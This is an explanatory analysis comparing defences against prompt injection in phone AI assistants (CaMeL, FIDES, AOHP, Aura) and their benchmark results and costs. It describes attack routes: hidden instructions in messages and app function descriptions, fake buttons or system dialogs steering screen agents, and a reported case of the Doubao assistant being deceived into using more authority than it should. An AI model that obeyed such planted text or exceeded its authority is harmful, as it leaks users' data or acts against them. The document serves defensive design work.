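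Suppose an attacker has taken over Lisa's account, and her message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail. The instruction may completely control the second model's output, but at worst it adds a strange ingredient, such as "forward all mail to this address", to the user's shopping list, because the program has no step that sends anything and the attacker can't add one.

That strange ingredient is still a stored instruction, like the label on the tea app's timer. If the shopping app returns it next week without the label marking it as untrusted, the code may treat it as the user's own text. To prevent this, a phone would have to keep those untrusted labels with the data inside each app, or treat everything that apps return as untrusted.

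CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of agent tests that Ahn and Lee also used, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. Its models also typically read and wrote nearly three times as much text. In return, its guarantee holds however clever the attack is, although it covers only what the written rules forbid.

On a phone, the planner still reads some untrusted text. On Android, an app's developer writes the descriptions of the app's functions, and the planner has to read them to choose a function. A malicious app could hide an instruction in a description. This attack is much harder than sending an email because the user would have to install the app first. A phone maker would still need to review the descriptions or have the planner rely on standard ones, which Apple's schemas could provide.

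FIDES, a 2025 system from Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides untrusted results from the planner by default but can reveal them when the task requires it. After that, its rules prevent the planner from taking sensitive actions.

Screen control is a much harder fit, because an agent normally has to look at the screen to decide where to tap. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out all the steps and branches before seeing any screen. Hidden instructions then couldn't add steps, but a fake button could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. On a set of desktop tasks, the method kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A phone assistant that lost that much performance would probably fail as a product.

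### AOHP keeps private data from the assistant

CaMeL protects the planner from untrusted text, while *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mainly protects private data from the agent. AOHP is a modified, open-source version of Android from researchers at Tsinghua University, Peking University and the University of Hong Kong.

When an agent opens a payment page in AOHP, it sees a placeholder such as "payment-card" with an identifier, while the card number stays in a system-controlled vault. To pay, the agent asks a trusted component to put the card number into a particular field. That component checks the data's source, destination and purpose, gets the user's approval if necessary, and fills in the field itself. Labels follow the value if the agent copies it or combines it with something else. The system does this for app screens, files, notifications and function responses, so it covers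 more of what an agent reads than any other design here.

The researchers tested AOHP with the OpenClaw agent on 30 tasks in real apps, such as creating a contact from a text message or moving a meeting after a colleague's reply. They gave partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| | Ordinary Android | AOHP |
|---|---|---|
| Average completion | 54.44% | 75.56% |
| Tasks fully completed | 13 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
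| Time for the 11 tasks both completed | 33.94 minutes | 18.93 minutes |
| Tokens for those 11 tasks | 7.10 million | 3.44 million |

Most of the gain probably comes from features of AOHP other than its protections, namely structured descriptions of screens, direct access to files and a way to catch short-lived notifications. Nobody ran AOHP with its protections off, so these results don't show whether the protections save time or add to it.

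The security test was much smaller. The researchers wrote a payment app, marked its sensitive fields themselves and ran five checks, and AOHP passed them all. For example, account and card details appeared only as placeholders, and payments required consent. They didn't attack the system repeatedly, so there is no attack success rate. The test shows that the mechanism works in a cooperative app, but it gives little evidence of how it would do in an app whose developer marked nothing.

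In that case AOHP falls back on rules that detect data likely to be sensitive. Card numbers have a recognisable form, but a friend's message about a diagnosis does not, so it would probably reach the agent as plain text. A stranger could also steer the agent's plan by putting instructions in ordinary text, though not past the approval step for sensitive actions.

### Aura replaces tapping with app agents

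*Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (2026) introduced Aura, which gets rid of screen control. Aura's designers first examined the assistant on ByteDance's Doubao phone. That assistant relied on a powerful Android permission to generate touches and keystrokes, according to *Turing Test on Screen* (2026). The designers found that fake apps, misleading screens and hidden instructions could all deceive the assistant, and that it could end up using more authority than it should.

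In Aura, a system agent interprets the user's request and passes parts of it to agents belonging to individual apps, each in its own sandbox. A central agent kernel handles all communication between the agents. It checks each agent's identity cryptographically, filters incoming text, labels what goes into memory, compares the agents' steps with the plan and records what they do. The clinic would supply its own agent, so the system agent would not need to find the cancel button on a screenshot.

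Aura's designers compared it with the Doubao assistant on MobileSafetyBench, a set of phone tasks that includes risky situations. Aura completed 94.3% of the low-risk tasks, while Doubao completed roughly 75%. In the high-risk tasks, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time on Aura and roughly 40% on Doubao. Aura was also nearly ten times as fast, which makes sense because it doesn't wait for screens to load after every tap.

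This is the best result against attacks for a phone design, but Aura and Doubao differ in several ways. Doubao had to work with apps as they were, while Aura assumes that apps cooperate. Some of Aura's defences also depend on judging the meaning of text, so they resemble the safeguards in the prompt and the model more than CaMeL's rules. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

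### Which routes the designs cover

| Design | Declared actions | Reading | Screen control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Code checks every call | Covers data that functions return | Not covered; a later version loses much of its usefulness | Tests on general agent tasks, none on a phone |
| AOHP | Sensitive calls need approval | Hides marked or recognisable private data in screens, files and notifications | Sensitive fields and buttons need approval | 30 tasks without attacks; five checks in one app |
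| Aura | App agents replace them | The kernel filters and labels what agents exchange | Removed | One set of phone tasks, compared with Doubao |
| AgenticOS | Only those in the manifest | Only sources in the manifest | Removed | None |

Two of the four remove screen control, which no outside app developer can do to Gemini today. A design that kept it would need a reliable way to identify what is on the screen. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of independent phone agents, found that Android gives them no trusted way to distinguish a genuine system dialog from one drawn by an attacker. The preinstalled assistant may be better able to do this because the system runs its screen sessions, but it would have no advantage in spotting a fake button inside a permitted app.

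These designs could also be combined to help with the European dispute. A rival's model could write the plan from the user's request, as in CaMeL, and the phone's own code could run it, with the mail held in a vault, as in AOHP. A dishonest assistant would learn that the user wanted a noodle recipe but wouldn't see Lisa's message. Apple's Trusted System Agent could work this way if code enforced the limits. The Commission could test such an intermediary more easily than it could test whether a rival was "adequately hardened".

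This approach would not suit every request. Someone who asks "What did Lisa think of the flat?" wants an assistant that reads the message and discusses it. The phone's own model could write the answer, but then the user would be getting Apple's or Google's assistant instead of the rival they chose, which the DMA is meant to prevent.

### What these designs would cost

The clearest loss is on errands whose steps depend on something the assistant hasn't read yet. If the user says "do what Lisa asks in her email", a planner that can't see the email can't write the program. The assistant can show the user Lisa's request and wait for a new instruction, which is safe but leaves the user with most of the work they hoped to avoid. These errands are common, and they look exactly like an injection, because in both cases someone else's text determines what the assistant does.

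A missing label lets private data out, and an unnecessary one blocks a harmless message. The phone can usually tell which app supplied a value, but a mail app returns messages from Lisa and from a stranger through the same function, so its developer would have to label each message with its sender. Apple already asks developers to report whether an item is private, shared or public, and a developer who gets that wrong would also get finer labels wrong.

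This would be extra work for developers, who so far have had few reasons to adopt AppFunctions. Apple could limit this work more easily because it could write the rules for each schema once, as it does with risk data and unlocking rules. Aura would require the most work, since every app would need its own agent, and an app maker who dislikes assistants would have little reason to build one.

Labels also can't protect a user from false information, such as a stranger's claim that the clinic has cancelled an appointment. A label can show that the claim came from an unknown sender, but that is little help to a user who is driving and not looking at the screen.

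Finally, the phone asks the user about every doubtful flow. At the rate Ahn and Lee found for a rule that trusted only the user's own words, someone who gave an assistant 20 errands a day with sensitive inputs would face about eight extra questions, though Ahn and Lee's tasks weren't a sample of what phone users ask for. Questions that name the source of the data should be easier to answer than a bare "Send message?", but eight a day is enough to make people careless. The phone could ask less often by remembering answers, so that a user who often texts the same colleague approves mail-based messages to them once, but that approval would also have let through the sentence about the fertility clinic.
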